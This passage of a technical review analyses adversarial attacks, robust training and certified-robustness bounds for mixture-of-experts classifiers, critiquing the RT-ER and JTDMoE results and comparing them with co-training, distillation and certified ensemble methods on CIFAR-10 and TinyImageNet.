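Under top-1 routing, the network runs only the expert with the largest weight, so each prediction takes about as much computation as a single expert would, even though it stores several.

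Top-1 routing also makes the output jump. Suppose two experts give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the router weights them 0.55 and 0.45. The full average is 0.63, while top-1 routing returns 0.9. If a tiny perturbation shifts the weights to 0.49 and 0.51, the average falls only to 0.59, but the top-1 output drops to 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues used four experts, top-1 routing and a router with a single fully connected layer. The experts were ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and small pretrained vision transformers on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

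### Which part breaks

To find the weak part of the standard network, they attacked it in three ways, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on TinyImageNet. The first attack followed the gradient of the whole network. The second targeted the experts while keeping the routing weights fixed. The third aimed to change the router's choice while the experts still received the original image. They then tested each finished perturbation on the whole network. Accuracies are in per cent.

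| Standard network | Clean | Attack on the whole | Attack on the experts | Attack on the router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50-step PGD | 92.14 | 52.54 | 3.11 | 54.67 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 92.14 | 14.25 | 2.95 | 55.20 |
| TinyImageNet, 50-step PGD | 82.05 | 34.53 | 29.21 | 59.00 |
| TinyImageNet, AutoAttack | 82.05 | 14.24 | 26.11 | 58.95 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the experts are far more vulnerable than the router, and attributed this to the experts' greater complexity.

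The CIFAR-10 rows also show that the attacks on the whole network were weak. A perturbation designed to mislead the experts is also a permitted perturbation of the whole network, so the true robust accuracy is at most 2.95%. PGD on the whole network overstated it by almost 50 points and AutoAttack by at least 11. The discontinuous top-1 choice is a likely cause, because the gradient contains no information about how to change which expert is selected. To get around this, Zhang and colleagues also attacked a smooth substitute that averages all four experts, but a perturbation that fools the average may not fool the selected expert, and accuracy fell only to 46.02%.

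The router's 54.67% is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it a lot. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an adversarially trained network that recognises human actions in video clips. The network had four experts, top-1 routing and a clean accuracy just under 50%. PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 42.20% when it targeted the router and to 31.98% when it targeted the experts. Targeting the experts also lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-10.

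Their stronger router attack reversed that order. It favours perturbations that change the router's output a lot for their size, and it steers each clip towards the expert the router had weighted least. It left 18.13% accuracy, while their best attack on the experts left 28.11%. Attacking the router and the whole network together left 4.95%, compared with 22.09% for PGD on the whole network. Another network, trained with a defence designed for video, kept 22.20% accuracy under AutoAttack and none under the joint attack.

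Video networks may behave differently from image networks, and the video network was adversarially trained, but the comparison suggests that PGD is a poor test of a router's robustness. The experts in the CIFAR-10 network are clearly vulnerable, but its router may seem robust only because of the attack used.

### Training the runner-up expert

Ordinary adversarial training gave the CIFAR-10 mixture 79.08% clean accuracy and 53.74% accuracy under PGD after 130 passes through the training data. Training was also unstable, with clean accuracy falling by more than 20 points and robust accuracy by more than 10 between passes 80 and 90. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a routing change that sent attacked images to a still-vulnerable expert. Under top-1 routing, each image trains only the selected expert, so the others can stay weak without affecting the loss.

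Their remedy, RT-ER (robust training with experts' robustification), adds a term for the expert that the router ranks second on the attacked image. The trainer minimises

maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of CE( F_R(x + δ), y ) + β·KL( f₂(x + δ), f₂(x) ).

CE is the cross-entropy loss of the whole network on the true class y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the second-ranked expert's outputs on the attacked and the original image. The KL term resembles the one in TRADES, but it applies to a single expert that did not take part in the prediction. If a perturbation changes the router's choice, that expert is the most likely replacement, so it should already be stable. Training runs one extra expert, but prediction takes no extra computation. In their appendix, however, Zhang and colleagues write the KL term as a sum over all the experts, which would take more computation during training, so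 it isn't clear which version produced the results.

They compared RT-ER with adversarial training, TRADES and AdvMoE on CIFAR-10. AdvMoE, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues introduced in *Robust Mixture of Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), alternates adversarial training between the router and the experts.

| Training method | Clean | PGD: whole / experts / router | AutoAttack: whole / experts / router |
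|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 79.08 | 53.74 / 73.85 / 78.91 | – |
| TRADES | 83.81 | 52.54 / 72.72 / 76.63 | 38.90 / 54.72 / 56.84 |
| AdvMoE | 76.83 | 58.67 / 73.79 / 74.03 | 44.17 / 54.62 / 55.06 |
| RT-ER | 77.81 (75.92 in the AutoAttack test) | 69.09 / 75.71 / 72.28 | 54.36 / 57.86 / 54.84 |

RT-ER has the highest accuracy under attacks on the whole network. Under AutoAttack, it leads AdvMoE by 10.2 points and TRADES by 15.5. It leads plain adversarial training by 15.35 points, but that lead was measured only under PGD. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of each of the other methods by about 14 points more than PGD did. If it did the same to plain adversarial training, RT-ER would keep most of this lead.

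TRADES's clean accuracy is six to eight points higher than RT-ER's. Zhang and colleagues write that RT-ER is slightly better than TRADES on clean images and 10.42 points better under attack, but those are the differences between RT-ER and AdvMoE. RT-ER has two different clean accuracies, so the PGD and AutoAttack tests probably used different training runs.

An AutoAttack accuracy of 54.36% would make this network about as robust as the TRADES WideResNet used in earlier blends (53.09%), although each of its experts is much smaller. The figure calls for some caution because AutoAttack badly overstated the robustness of the standard mixture. RT-ER also seems to have made the router more vulnerable than the experts. Attacks on the router now reduce accuracy more than attacks on the experts under both PGD and AutoAttack, and RT-ER has the lowest accuracy under router attacks of the methods in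 the table. A joint attack of the kind used on video networks would be a more demanding test.

Raising the weight β on the extra term from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 81.68% to 77.81% and raised accuracy under PGD from 64.13% to 69.09%. At β = 9, training failed and accuracy was 10%, which is chance. An expert can make the extra term zero by giving every image the same output, and a large β favors this constant output before the network has learned anything.

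The gain did not require four experts or top-1 routing. With three, four and five experts, accuracy under PGD was 69.03%, 69.09% and 70.00%, respectively, and clean accuracy rose by about two points with each added expert. When the router used two experts per image, RT-ER reached 70.05% under PGD, compared with 54.65% for adversarial training.

On TinyImageNet the gain was smaller. RT-ER had 56.79% accuracy under PGD on the whole network, compared with 50.94% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower. Attacks on the experts were stronger here and reduced accuracy to 46.32% and 42.09%, respectively. The figures for router attacks are unusable because they are about 13 points above the same networks' clean accuracies, and an attack should not raise accuracy.

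### The radius for one network

To certify the robust half, Zhang and colleagues bound how much its probability for the predicted class y can change. Suppose that a perturbation δ changes expert i's probability for y by at most Lᵢ‖δ‖, and its routing weight by at most rᵢ‖δ‖. The total change is the sum of a router part and an expert part:

Σ [ aᵢ(x + δ) − aᵢ(x) ]·fᵢ(x + δ) + Σ aᵢ(x)·[ fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x) ].

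The router part allows for new weights on the experts' new outputs. If expert i never gives the class a probability above Mᵢ, which is at most 1, the router part is no larger than Σ rᵢMᵢ‖δ‖. The expert part keeps the old weights and is no larger than Σ aᵢ(x)·Lᵢ‖δ‖. The probability of y therefore changes by at most S‖δ‖, where

S = Σ ( rᵢMᵢ + aᵢ(x)·Lᵢ ).

This much is correct. They then give m/S as the certified radius, where m is the margin, because they reason that the prediction stands as long as y's probability changes by less than the margin. But this ignores that a rival class's probability can also rise, which the ordinary Lipschitz certificate accounts for by dividing the margin by twice the Lipschitz constant.

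A network with two classes and one expert is enough to show the error. With only one expert, there is no routing choice, so r = 0. Suppose the input is a single number, and after a shift of δ the expert gives the predicted class a probability of 0.8 − δ and the other class 0.2 + δ. Each probability has a slope of magnitude 1, so S = 1, and the margin before the shift is 0.6.

| Shift δ | Predicted class | Other class | Lead |
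|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

The formula certifies a radius of 0.6, but the prediction flips just beyond 0.3. Adding the rival's slope to the denominator gives the correct radius, 0.6/2 = 0.3.

### The radius for the pair

The bound for the pair combines the same analysis with the margin lemma, under which the robust half's lead has to stay at or above the threshold (1 − α)/α. For a rival class k, it is

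( F_R^y(x) − F_R^k(x) − (1 − α)/α ) / Σ ( 2rᵢ + aᵢ(x)·(Lᵢ^y + Lᵢ^k) ),

where Lᵢ^y and Lᵢ^k are expert i's constants for the two classes. The certified radius is the smallest value over all rivals.

This denominator includes both the fall of the predicted class and the rise of its rival. At α = 1 the blend is F_R, so its radius should match the single-network radius, but it doesn't. When every Mᵢ is 1 and each expert has the same constant for all classes, the pair's denominator is 2S and its radius is half the single-network radius. In the two-class example, the pair's formula gives the true distance, 0.3. The single-network theorem therefore needs correcting, and the bound for the blend does not depend on that theorem's error.

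The pair's bound is looser than necessary. Let gᵢ be expert i's lead of y over k, which is between −1 and 1. The router's contribution to the change in the network's lead is the sum of each weight's change times gᵢ, so it is at most Σ rᵢ‖δ‖, and rᵢ can replace 2rᵢ in the bound. With four experts, every rᵢ equal to 0.1, every expert constant equal to 1, a margin of 0.6 and α = 0.8, the published radius is 0.35/2.8 = 0.125. Using rᵢ raises it to 0.35/2.4, or about 0.146.

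Agreement between the experts raises the certified radius further. The routing weights sum to 1, so changing them only moves weight between experts, which doesn't affect the mixture's lead if the experts' leads are equal. If the experts' leads stay within a range of width w throughout the ball, the router term is at most (w/2)·Σ rᵢ. In the same example, w = 0.4 gives a radius of about 0.168.

### Why the bounds do not cover the tested networks

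Both bounds assume that each routing weight changes gradually. Under top-1 routing, the selected expert has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so where two experts tie, an arbitrarily small perturbation can change a weight by 1, and no finite rᵢ bounds this change. The experiments used top-1 routing except in one comparison with top-2 routing, which has the same kind of jump. The theorems therefore do not apply to these networks without a separate proof that the router's choice stays fixed near the input.

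Zhang and colleagues also take the formulas as support for making every expert robust. This follows if the router gives weight to all of them. Under top-1 routing, however, aᵢ(x) is zero for every expert but one, so the other experts' constants drop out of the denominator. The argument for training the runner-up must therefore rest on what happens when the router switches experts, which the bound cannot capture.

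The outputs must also lie between 0 and 1, because the limit on the router part and the margin lemma both depend on this. The theorem for one network includes the condition Mᵢ ≤ 1, but the general definition of the experts allows any output. If an implementation averages logits, neither radius is valid.

Zhang and colleagues report no numerical radii or values for the constants, so the bounds guided training but did not certify particular images. They published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, and its proceedings page lists no correction.

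Top-1 routing can still have a valid certificate if the router has its own certified radius. Suppose the router computes a linear score for each expert directly from the image. The selected expert stays the same until the perturbation exceeds its score lead over some other expert, divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. Within that radius only one expert is used, so the rest of the certificate is the ordinary Lipschitz radius for a blend, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. For an ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, the dual norm is a sum of 3,072 absolute values. If the two weight vectors differ by an average of 0.01 per entry, a lead of 0.5 keeps the selection fixed for perturbations up to about 4/255, half the usual budget.

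A router with a controlled Lipschitz constant would make this distance easier to bound. *L2R* (2026) describes such a scoring rule. With a little Gaussian noise in the router's input, an ordinary linear router kept the same top expert 97.4% of the time, and the new rule raised this to 98.5%. In a compressed version of the router, the difference was much larger, 98.5% against 67.3%. However, random noise is a milder test than an attack, and the top expert still changes abruptly at a tie, however smooth the scores are.

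### Smoothing a network that switches experts

Randomized smoothing is a simpler solution because its theorem holds for any base classifier, even a discontinuous one. A smoothed mixture of experts can therefore be the robust half of a blend. The radii already derived for smoothed models apply, and no constants are needed for the router or experts.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CertMoE* that smoothing is unreliable for mixtures of experts unless the certifier also checks the routing. They list the dual-model work among methods without a formal guarantee, which is too strict for its theorems but fair for the networks tested. In *CertMoE*'s experiments, language models classify short texts, and the attacker may change a limited number of words. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over copies of the text with random words masked. In the two models examined layer by layer, perturbations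 changed the selected experts for more than half of the tokens (words or parts of words).

Their method first certifies that the selected experts stay within a larger pool. It then certifies the prediction of a network restricted to that pool, and takes the smaller of the two radii. The table gives results for one model with 60 experts per layer, on 100 film-review sentences. A certificate is broken if an attack changed the smoothed prediction within the certified radius.

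| Routing check | Inputs certified | Certificates broken |
|---|---|---|
| None (RanMASK, an existing method) | 94% | 32.98% |
| Exactly the same experts | 0% | – |
| Pool of 12 experts | 64% | 6.25% |
| Pool of 24 experts | 69% | 44.93% |
| Pool of 36 experts | 84% | 48.19% |
| Pool of 48 experts | 93% | 40.86% |

The results with larger pools cast doubt on Wang, Gao and colleagues' explanation that changes in routing broke the certificates. A proof that the experts stay within a pool of 48, followed by a proof that the restricted network keeps its answer, should be as valid as one with a pool of 12. Yet attacks broke more of the certificates with larger pools than of those with no routing check.

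The more likely cause is how the certifier calculates the radius. The formula contains a constant for how strongly a changed word can affect the vote. Its true value depends on the altered sentence, which is unknown when the radius is calculated, so the method estimates the constant from samples. Setting it to 1 would be safe but would shrink the radii. The experiments include no ordinary network without routing, so they don't show how often the same estimate fails there. A 10% allowance for failure, together with sampling error in the votes, could account for some broken certificates but hardly for a third of them.

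The routing check certifies only which experts a layer selects most often, counted over the whole sentence and averaged over masked copies. The network routes each token separately, so a single token can still reach an expert outside the pool, and the restricted network may then give a different answer from the original.

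## When joint training beats separate training

Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS leave both networks unchanged and adjust only how they are combined. Zhang and colleagues instead trained both networks in their mixture of experts together, so that each could adapt to the other. On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained pair did much better than a blend of the same two networks trained separately, although the experiment does not show that coordination was the cause.

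### Two updates for every batch

Their method, JTDMoE (joint training for a dual model based on mixture of experts), starts from a finished standard network and a robust network already trained with RT-ER. The mixing weight α stays fixed throughout. For each batch of training images, the method makes two updates:

1. It attacks the robust network with PGD and updates that network alone, using the RT-ER loss.
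2. It runs both networks on the unaltered images, averages their outputs with weight α, and updates both networks to lower the blend's cross-entropy loss.

Zhang and colleagues describe joint training as a bi-level problem, in which the pair minimises its loss on clean images subject to the robust network minimising its own loss under attack. The algorithm takes one step on each loss in turn, which is close to minimising their sum when the steps are small. Neither step uses attacks on the blend, and the standard network never trains on attacked images.

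The aim is to enlarge the robust network's margins. The certified bound for the pair grows if α or the margin rises, or if the Lipschitz constants fall. Zhang and colleagues rejected a higher α because it lowers clean accuracy, and they thought RT-ER had already dealt with the constants, so they focused on the margin. They had also noticed that raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 barely helped against attacks on the standard half. They concluded that the robust half made low-confidence predictions, which the standard half could easily outweigh.

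The blend's clean loss also gives the robust network a smaller gradient on clean images that the standard network already handles well. Let p and q be the probabilities that the standard and robust networks give the true class, so that the blend gives it P = (1 − α)p + αq. The robust network then receives the gradient of its own cross-entropy loss multiplied by αq/P. With α = 0.7 and q = 0.40, this factor is 0.49 when p = 0.99 and 0.95 when p = 0.05. Some gradient remains even when p = 1, because at this α the standard network can contribute at most 0.3 to P.

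### Results under PGD

The table compares separately trained pairs with the joint pair under 50-step PGD, using the same attack budgets as the earlier tests. Accuracies are in per cent. In the last two columns, the attack targets only one of the two classifiers, but the accuracy is still that of the blend.

| | Clean | Attack on the blend | Attack on the robust half | Attack on the standard half |
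|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Separate, α = 0.7 | 89.81 | 67.81 | 79.47 | 52.93 |
| Separate, α = 0.8 | 87.58 | 68.27 | 77.25 | 54.99 |
| Separate, α = 0.9 | 83.27 | 70.73 | 75.03 | 60.87 |
| Joint, α = 0.7 | 92.29 | 74.62 | 85.42 | 68.73 |
| **TinyImageNet** | | | | |
| Separate, α = 0.7 | 80.74 | 53.11 | 68.92 | 47.39 |
| Separate, α = 0.8 | 77.89 | 55.27 | 65.94 | 55.16 |
| Separate, α = 0.9 | 74.20 | 56.58 | 61.95 | 62.80 |
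| Joint, α = 0.7 | 84.91 | 57.39 | 69.58 | 53.32 |

At α = 0.7, joint training raises clean accuracy by 2.48 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.17 points on TinyImageNet. It also raises accuracy under attacks on the blend, by 6.81 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.28 points on TinyImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, attacks on the standard half of the blend always do the most damage, even though an attack on the whole blend has more information and should be at least as strong. The attack on the blend is therefore missing many harmful perturbations. An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, so robust accuracy is at most 52.93%, 54.99% and 60.87% for the separate pairs and 68.73% for the joint pair. The joint pair still beats all three on both clean and robust accuracy.

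On TinyImageNet, the same rule gives 47.39%, 55.16% and 56.58% for the separately trained pairs and 53.32% for the jointly trained pair. Joint training at α = 0.7 is therefore slightly less robust than separate training at α = 0.8, but its clean accuracy is seven percentage points higher.

### Results under AutoAttack

AutoAttack makes a much larger difference on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues report it in figures only for α = 0.7.

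| | Clean | Blend | Robust-half column | Standard-half column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, separate | 89.81 | 33.64 | 34.20 | 14.34 |
| CIFAR-10, joint | 92.29 | 54.55 | 51.13 | 45.55 |
| TinyImageNet, separate | 80.74 | 51.27 | 56.25 | 26.88 |
| TinyImageNet, joint | 84.91 | 52.91 | 60.98 | 28.82 |

If the columns have the same meaning as in the PGD table, the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 14.34% for the separate pair and 45.55% for the joint one. Joint training would then add 31 points of robust accuracy to the pair. The RT-ER network alone has 54.36% robust accuracy and 75.92% clean accuracy. The joint pair would have about nine points less robust accuracy than the RT-ER network and 16 points more clean accuracy.

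The captions don't make clear what the last two columns measure. The PGD caption defines them as accuracy under attacks *on* each half, and the figures change with α, which a fixed network's own accuracy could not do. The AutoAttack caption defines them as the robust accuracy *of* each half. The CIFAR-10 standard network scored 14.25% on its own in an earlier test, almost the same as the 14.34% here, which supports reading the AutoAttack columns as each network's own accuracy. But the robust network scored 54.36% on its own, not 34.20%, although that may have been a different training run. And 45.55% would be extraordinarily high for a standard network that never trained on attacked images.

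If the second meaning is right, these columns don't measure the blend, and the best upper bounds on CIFAR-10 are 33.64% for the separate pair and 54.55% for the joint one. Joint training leads by at least 20 points under either meaning. On TinyImageNet, the bounds for the separate and joint pairs are 26.88% and 28.82% under the first meaning, and 47.39% (from the PGD test) and 52.91% under the second, so the advantage is between about two and six points. All of these networks use top-1 routing, which can cause gradient-based attacks to miss weaknesses, so stronger attacks could change the comparison.

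### Whether the margins explain the gain

Zhang and colleagues also compared margins on the CIFAR-10 test set before and after joint training. The margin rose in all ten classes, by an average of about 6.3%. The increase was 1.25% for ships, 10.27% for deer and 14.42% for dogs.

These gains are in the direction the theory predicts, but they look too small to explain the results. Since a margin cannot exceed 1, an average gain of 6.3% adds at most about 0.06. At α = 0.7 the threshold is 0.43, so a gain of that size would lift only images with attacked margins between roughly 0.37 and 0.43 above it. A fifth of the test set is unlikely to fall in such a narrow range. The margins under attack may have grown much more than these averages, and measuring them on the attacked images would show whether they did.

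A larger clean margin does not guarantee a larger certified radius either, because the second update can also raise the Lipschitz constants. The first update works against this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the constants before or after joint training.

### Missing controls

The joint pair received extra training that the separate pair did not, which matters because the original networks had room to improve. The standard CIFAR-10 network had 92.14% clean accuracy, about three points below the single ResNet-18 that Bai and colleagues used. On TinyImageNet, the joint pair's clean accuracy is 2.86 points above that of the standard network alone, even though the less accurate robust half has 70% of the weight. A fair baseline would train each half separately for the same number of additional updates.

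RT-ER also has no term that rewards correct answers on unaltered (clean) images, whereas the second update does. Some of the gain might therefore come from adding any clean loss to the robust network, even without a partner network. Earlier results make this a less likely explanation for the rise in robustness. In *Generalist* (Wang and Wang, 2023), weighting clean and attacked images equally in adversarial training raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 84.32% to 87.84% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.37% to 40.06%.

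A control that takes less compute would raise the robust half's confidence without training it. Suppose its probabilities under attack are 0.45 for the true class, 0.25 for the runner-up and 0.10 for each of three others. The margin of 0.20 is below the threshold of 0.43, so the standard half can change the blend's prediction. Halving the temperature raises the margin to 0.47, which is above the threshold. MixedNUTS showed that a formula of this kind can improve a blend, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the robust half lacked confidence. If reshaping the robust half's outputs gave the separately trained pair most of the gain from joint training, joint training itself would add little.

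The results also lack repeated runs. Training these networks can be unstable, so a single run is weak evidence for differences of a few points. The 20-point gain on CIFAR-10 is less likely to be due to chance than the small gains on TinyImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues repeated joint training on CIFAR-10 with the weight α fixed at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Clean accuracy rose during training at every weight, while accuracy under PGD stayed level or rose slightly. These runs show that the method works at several fixed weights, but they did not test changing the weight after training.

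JTDMoE's training attack targets only the robust half, so the method might also benefit from attacking the whole blend. J-TLAT, a 2026 method from Wang and colleagues, takes a similar step within a single video mixture of experts by training the components together to resist attacks that exploit weaknesses in how they interact.

### Two learners that become one network

Generalist also trains a standard and a robust learner side by side, but it averages their parameters and keeps only one network. The learners share an architecture, but one trains on clean images and the other on PGD images, each with its own loss and optimizer. After every update, a third set of parameters moves slightly towards a weighted average of the two learners. From epoch 75 onwards, both learners restart from this third set at regular intervals, which stops them drifting so far apart that averaging fails.

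Wang and Wang present Generalist as an alternative to joint training, by which they mean training one network on a combined loss. But Generalist is partly joint in the sense used for JTDMoE, since each learner regularly receives what the other has learned. The best schedule restarted the learners every five passes. It gave the robust learner all the weight at first, then shifted the weight to the clean learner between passes 80 and 120.

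With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Generalist reached 89.09% clean accuracy and 46.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES reached 83.91% clean and 48.20% under attack at its more robust setting, and 87.88% clean and 40.32% under attack at its more accurate one. With a larger WideResNet, Generalist beat TRADES on both measures, with 91.03% clean and 52.91% under attack. Wang and Wang chose the best checkpoint using test images, which probably inflates every method's scores somewhat. They also prove that the combined network's error falls as each learner improves, but the proof assumes convex losses, which deep networks do not have.

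Clean accuracy was highest when the learners restarted at an intermediate interval. Restarting very often, which couples the learners most closely, or very rarely, which keeps them most separate, gave lower clean accuracy but higher robustness.

### A frozen guide against one that keeps learning

*Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct comparison between a fixed and a co-trained partner. It uses a standard network to guide a robust one. The robust network receives an attacked image and learns to reproduce the guide's logits for the clean version. It has no other classification loss, so it learns the classes entirely from the guide.

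In the frozen version, the guide is finished before this training begins. In the co-trained version, both networks learn at once by minimising

‖robust logits at x + δ − guide logits at x‖² + cross-entropy of the guide at x,

where the first term is averaged over the classes. That term changes both networks, so the guide moves towards outputs that the robust network can match under attack. The second term keeps the guide accurate. At test time only the robust network runs.

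Cui and colleagues tested both versions alone and combined with two existing training methods, ALP and TRADES. ALP penalises differences between a network's logits on clean and attacked images. The table shows clean accuracy and then accuracy under twenty-step PGD, in per cent.

| | Frozen guide | Co-trained guide |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, guidance alone | 89.00 / 55.40 | 87.08 / 56.60 |
| CIFAR-10, with ALP | 86.58 / 55.74 | 85.05 / 57.60 |
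| CIFAR-10, with TRADES | 89.06 / 56.75 | 88.22 / 57.55 |
| CIFAR-100, guidance alone | 67.72 / 30.20 | 66.29 / 34.30 |
| CIFAR-100, with ALP | 63.46 / 31.27 | 62.67 / 35.25 |
| CIFAR-100, with TRADES | 71.27 / 28.70 | 70.03 / 33.01 |

In all six rows, co-training lowers clean accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points and raises robustness by about four points on CIFAR-100 and one or two on CIFAR-10. But the frozen guide was an ensemble of two large networks, while the co-trained one was a ResNet-18. The larger guide could explain why the frozen version has higher clean accuracy. It is harder to see why a smaller guide would add robustness unless co-training helped, though a simpler guide may also be easier to imitate.

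When the guide and the robust network also shared their convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 70.03% to 64.89%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 27.05% to 24.02%. The two networks seem to benefit from training together while learning separate features.

### Learning from two finished networks

Distillation keeps both original networks (the teachers) frozen and trains a new one (the student) to imitate them. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) describes a method in which a standard teacher supplies the targets for clean images and a robust teacher supplies the targets for attacked images. The standard teacher is usually far more confident, so its targets could dominate training. To prevent this, the method adjusts each teacher's temperature so that their probabilities are about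 equally spread out, and adjusts the loss weights so that the student learns from both at a similar speed.

On CIFAR-10, the student reached 88.20% clean accuracy and 47.44% under AutoAttack. Only the student has to run for each prediction, and the teachers can come from any source. But the balance between accuracy and robustness is fixed once the student is trained. Bai and colleagues call the results of distilling from such a pair impressive but object that the process is slow.

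The next table lists the results these methods and the jointly trained pair have achieved on CIFAR-10. The networks differ in size, so these results don't show which method is best.

| | Networks run per prediction | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTDMoE, α = 0.7 | 2 | 92.29 | 54.55 (or 45.55) |
| Generalist, ResNet-18 | 1 | 89.09 | 46.07 |
| Generalist, WideResNet-32-10 | 1 | 91.03 | 52.91 |
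| Co-trained guide with TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 1 | 88.22 | 52.86 |
| Two-teacher distillation | 1 | 88.20 | 47.44 |

MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, using larger networks trained separately. At least on CIFAR-10, better component networks have improved blends more than joint training has.

### Certified ensembles

None of these methods has certified results, but the choice between joint and separate training also arises for ensembles used as the base classifier in randomized smoothing. All members of such an ensemble are trained for the same goal, so the evidence applies to building the robust half of a blend, not to pairing that half with a standard classifier.

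Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, worked out what makes an ensemble robust. Let mⱼ be network j's lead for the true class over some rival, and wⱼ its weight. The ensemble keeps its answer within an ℓ2 radius r if, for every rival,

‖Σ wⱼ∇mⱼ(x)‖ ≤ (1/r)·Σ wⱼmⱼ(x) − br·Σ wⱼ,

where b limits how fast the networks' gradients can change. Large leads help, and so do gradients that point in different directions, because they partly cancel. For example, take two linear networks, each with a lead of 0.4 and a gradient of length 1. If the gradients are parallel, the average has a radius of 0.40. If they are at right angles, the average gradient has length 0.71 and the radius rises to 0.57.

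One joint training method adds two penalties for each pair of networks that both classify a noisy image correctly. The first is the length of the sum of the two networks' gradients, and the second grows as the correct class's lead over the runner-up shrinks in either network. Because the penalties apply to pairs, the networks must train together. With three networks on CIFAR-10, the method reached 30.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5, compared with 24.2% for an ordinary ensemble and 21.9% for a single network trained the same way but without the penalties.

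Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, found that separately trained members are diverse enough to help. Their networks differed only in the random seed. Averaging k of them multiplies the variance of the classification margin by

(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

where ζ is the correlation between networks. They estimated ζ at about 0 for the variation caused by training and 0.82 for the variation caused by noise in the input. Ten networks would therefore remove 90% of the training variance but only 16% of the noise variance. Lower variance makes the noisy votes more consistent and the certified radius larger.

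Ensembles of three to ten networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their best member. Most of the gain came from the first few networks. With ordinary noise training and σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, Horváth and colleagues report an average radius of 0.434 for one network, 0.486 for three, 0.510 for ten and 0.517 for fifty.

Adding more separately trained networks doesn't seem to match joint training at large radii. At a radius of 1.5 and σ = 1, ensembles of three networks trained separately with ordinary noise have similar certified accuracy in both groups' experiments, 15.9% for Yang and colleagues and 15.6% for Horváth and colleagues. Fifty separately trained networks reach only 15.8%, while three jointly trained ones reach 24.9%.

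However, much of that gain may not come from coordination, because the penalties also give each network larger leads and flatter gradients. MACER, a method that trains one network for large certified radii, reaches 23.4% at the same radius in Yang and colleagues' comparison, only 1.5 points less than the three jointly trained networks. To separate the two effects, they would have to apply similar penalties to each network on its own. The 30.3% from their stronger version is harder to explain this way.

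On ImageNet with ordinary noise training, joint training raised the ensemble's certified accuracy at a radius of 3 from 14.4% to 18.4%, but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 58.2% to 52.2%. Blending the ensemble with a standard classifier could recover some of that loss, so a jointly trained ensemble might be better suited to a blend than to use on its own.

### When joint training is worth it

The margin lemma implies that joint training has the most to gain on images that the robust classifier gets right under attack, but with a margin below the threshold. Attacking the robust classifier once, before any joint training, gives an estimate of the share of these images. If that share is close to zero, joint training can add robustness only by making the robust classifier itself more robust.

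The CIFAR-10 pair fits this condition under AutoAttack. The robust network alone kept 54.36% accuracy and the separately trained blend kept at most 33.64%, so there were probably at least 20 points to gain. Under PGD, the blend was only 1.28 points below the robust network, yet joint training added 6.81 points. Some of that improvement must therefore have come from one of the networks becoming more robust, or from the pair becoming harder to attack with PGD.

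Raising α or reshaping the robust network's confidence can also correct the predictions on these images, with far less computation. Joint training is worth considering when both fail. This is likely if the robust network is more confident in its errors on clean images than in its correct answers under attack. As α rises, the mixture then adopts those errors before it protects many of the correct answers. Reshaping confidence roughly preserves the order of the margins, which only training can reverse.

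Joint training also makes most sense when the user can choose α in advance. Suppose the standard half gives the true class 0.99 on a clean image, while the robust half gives it 0.30 and a wrong class 0.55. At α = 0.7, the blend gives the true class about 0.51 and the wrong class 0.39. The blend is right, so the joint loss puts limited pressure on the robust half to improve. Raising α to 0.9 changes the figures to 0.37 and 0.50, which makes the blend wrong. Lowering α from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the margin needed for protection from 0.43 to 0.67, so correct answers with margins between those values lose their protection. Drawing a random α for each batch might make a joint pair more flexible, but Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed in every run.

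Separate training is the better choice when the components or the mixing weight may change. Replacing either network requires running JTDMoE again, with a new attack for every batch, and JTDMoE needs access to the weights of both networks. Bai and colleagues add that training for accuracy and robustness at once may conflict with the techniques that achieve the best accuracy or the best robustness, such as pre-training the standard classifier on large datasets.

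If the robust classifier already has a certificate, that is another reason not to train it further. Any update to its weights can change its margins and Lipschitz constants, so the certificate would have to be recomputed. If the robust classifier is a smoothed model, computing the blend's clean loss would also require averaging over many noisy copies of every training image.

A compromise is to freeze the robust classifier and train only the standard one on the blend's loss. The margin lemma holds for any standard classifier, so every certified radius would stay valid at the same α. Training would focus the standard classifier on images where the robust one gives the true class little probability, since those are where the standard classifier can add clean accuracy. The robust classifier's margins would not increase, so this approach suits a pair in which they are already large enough.
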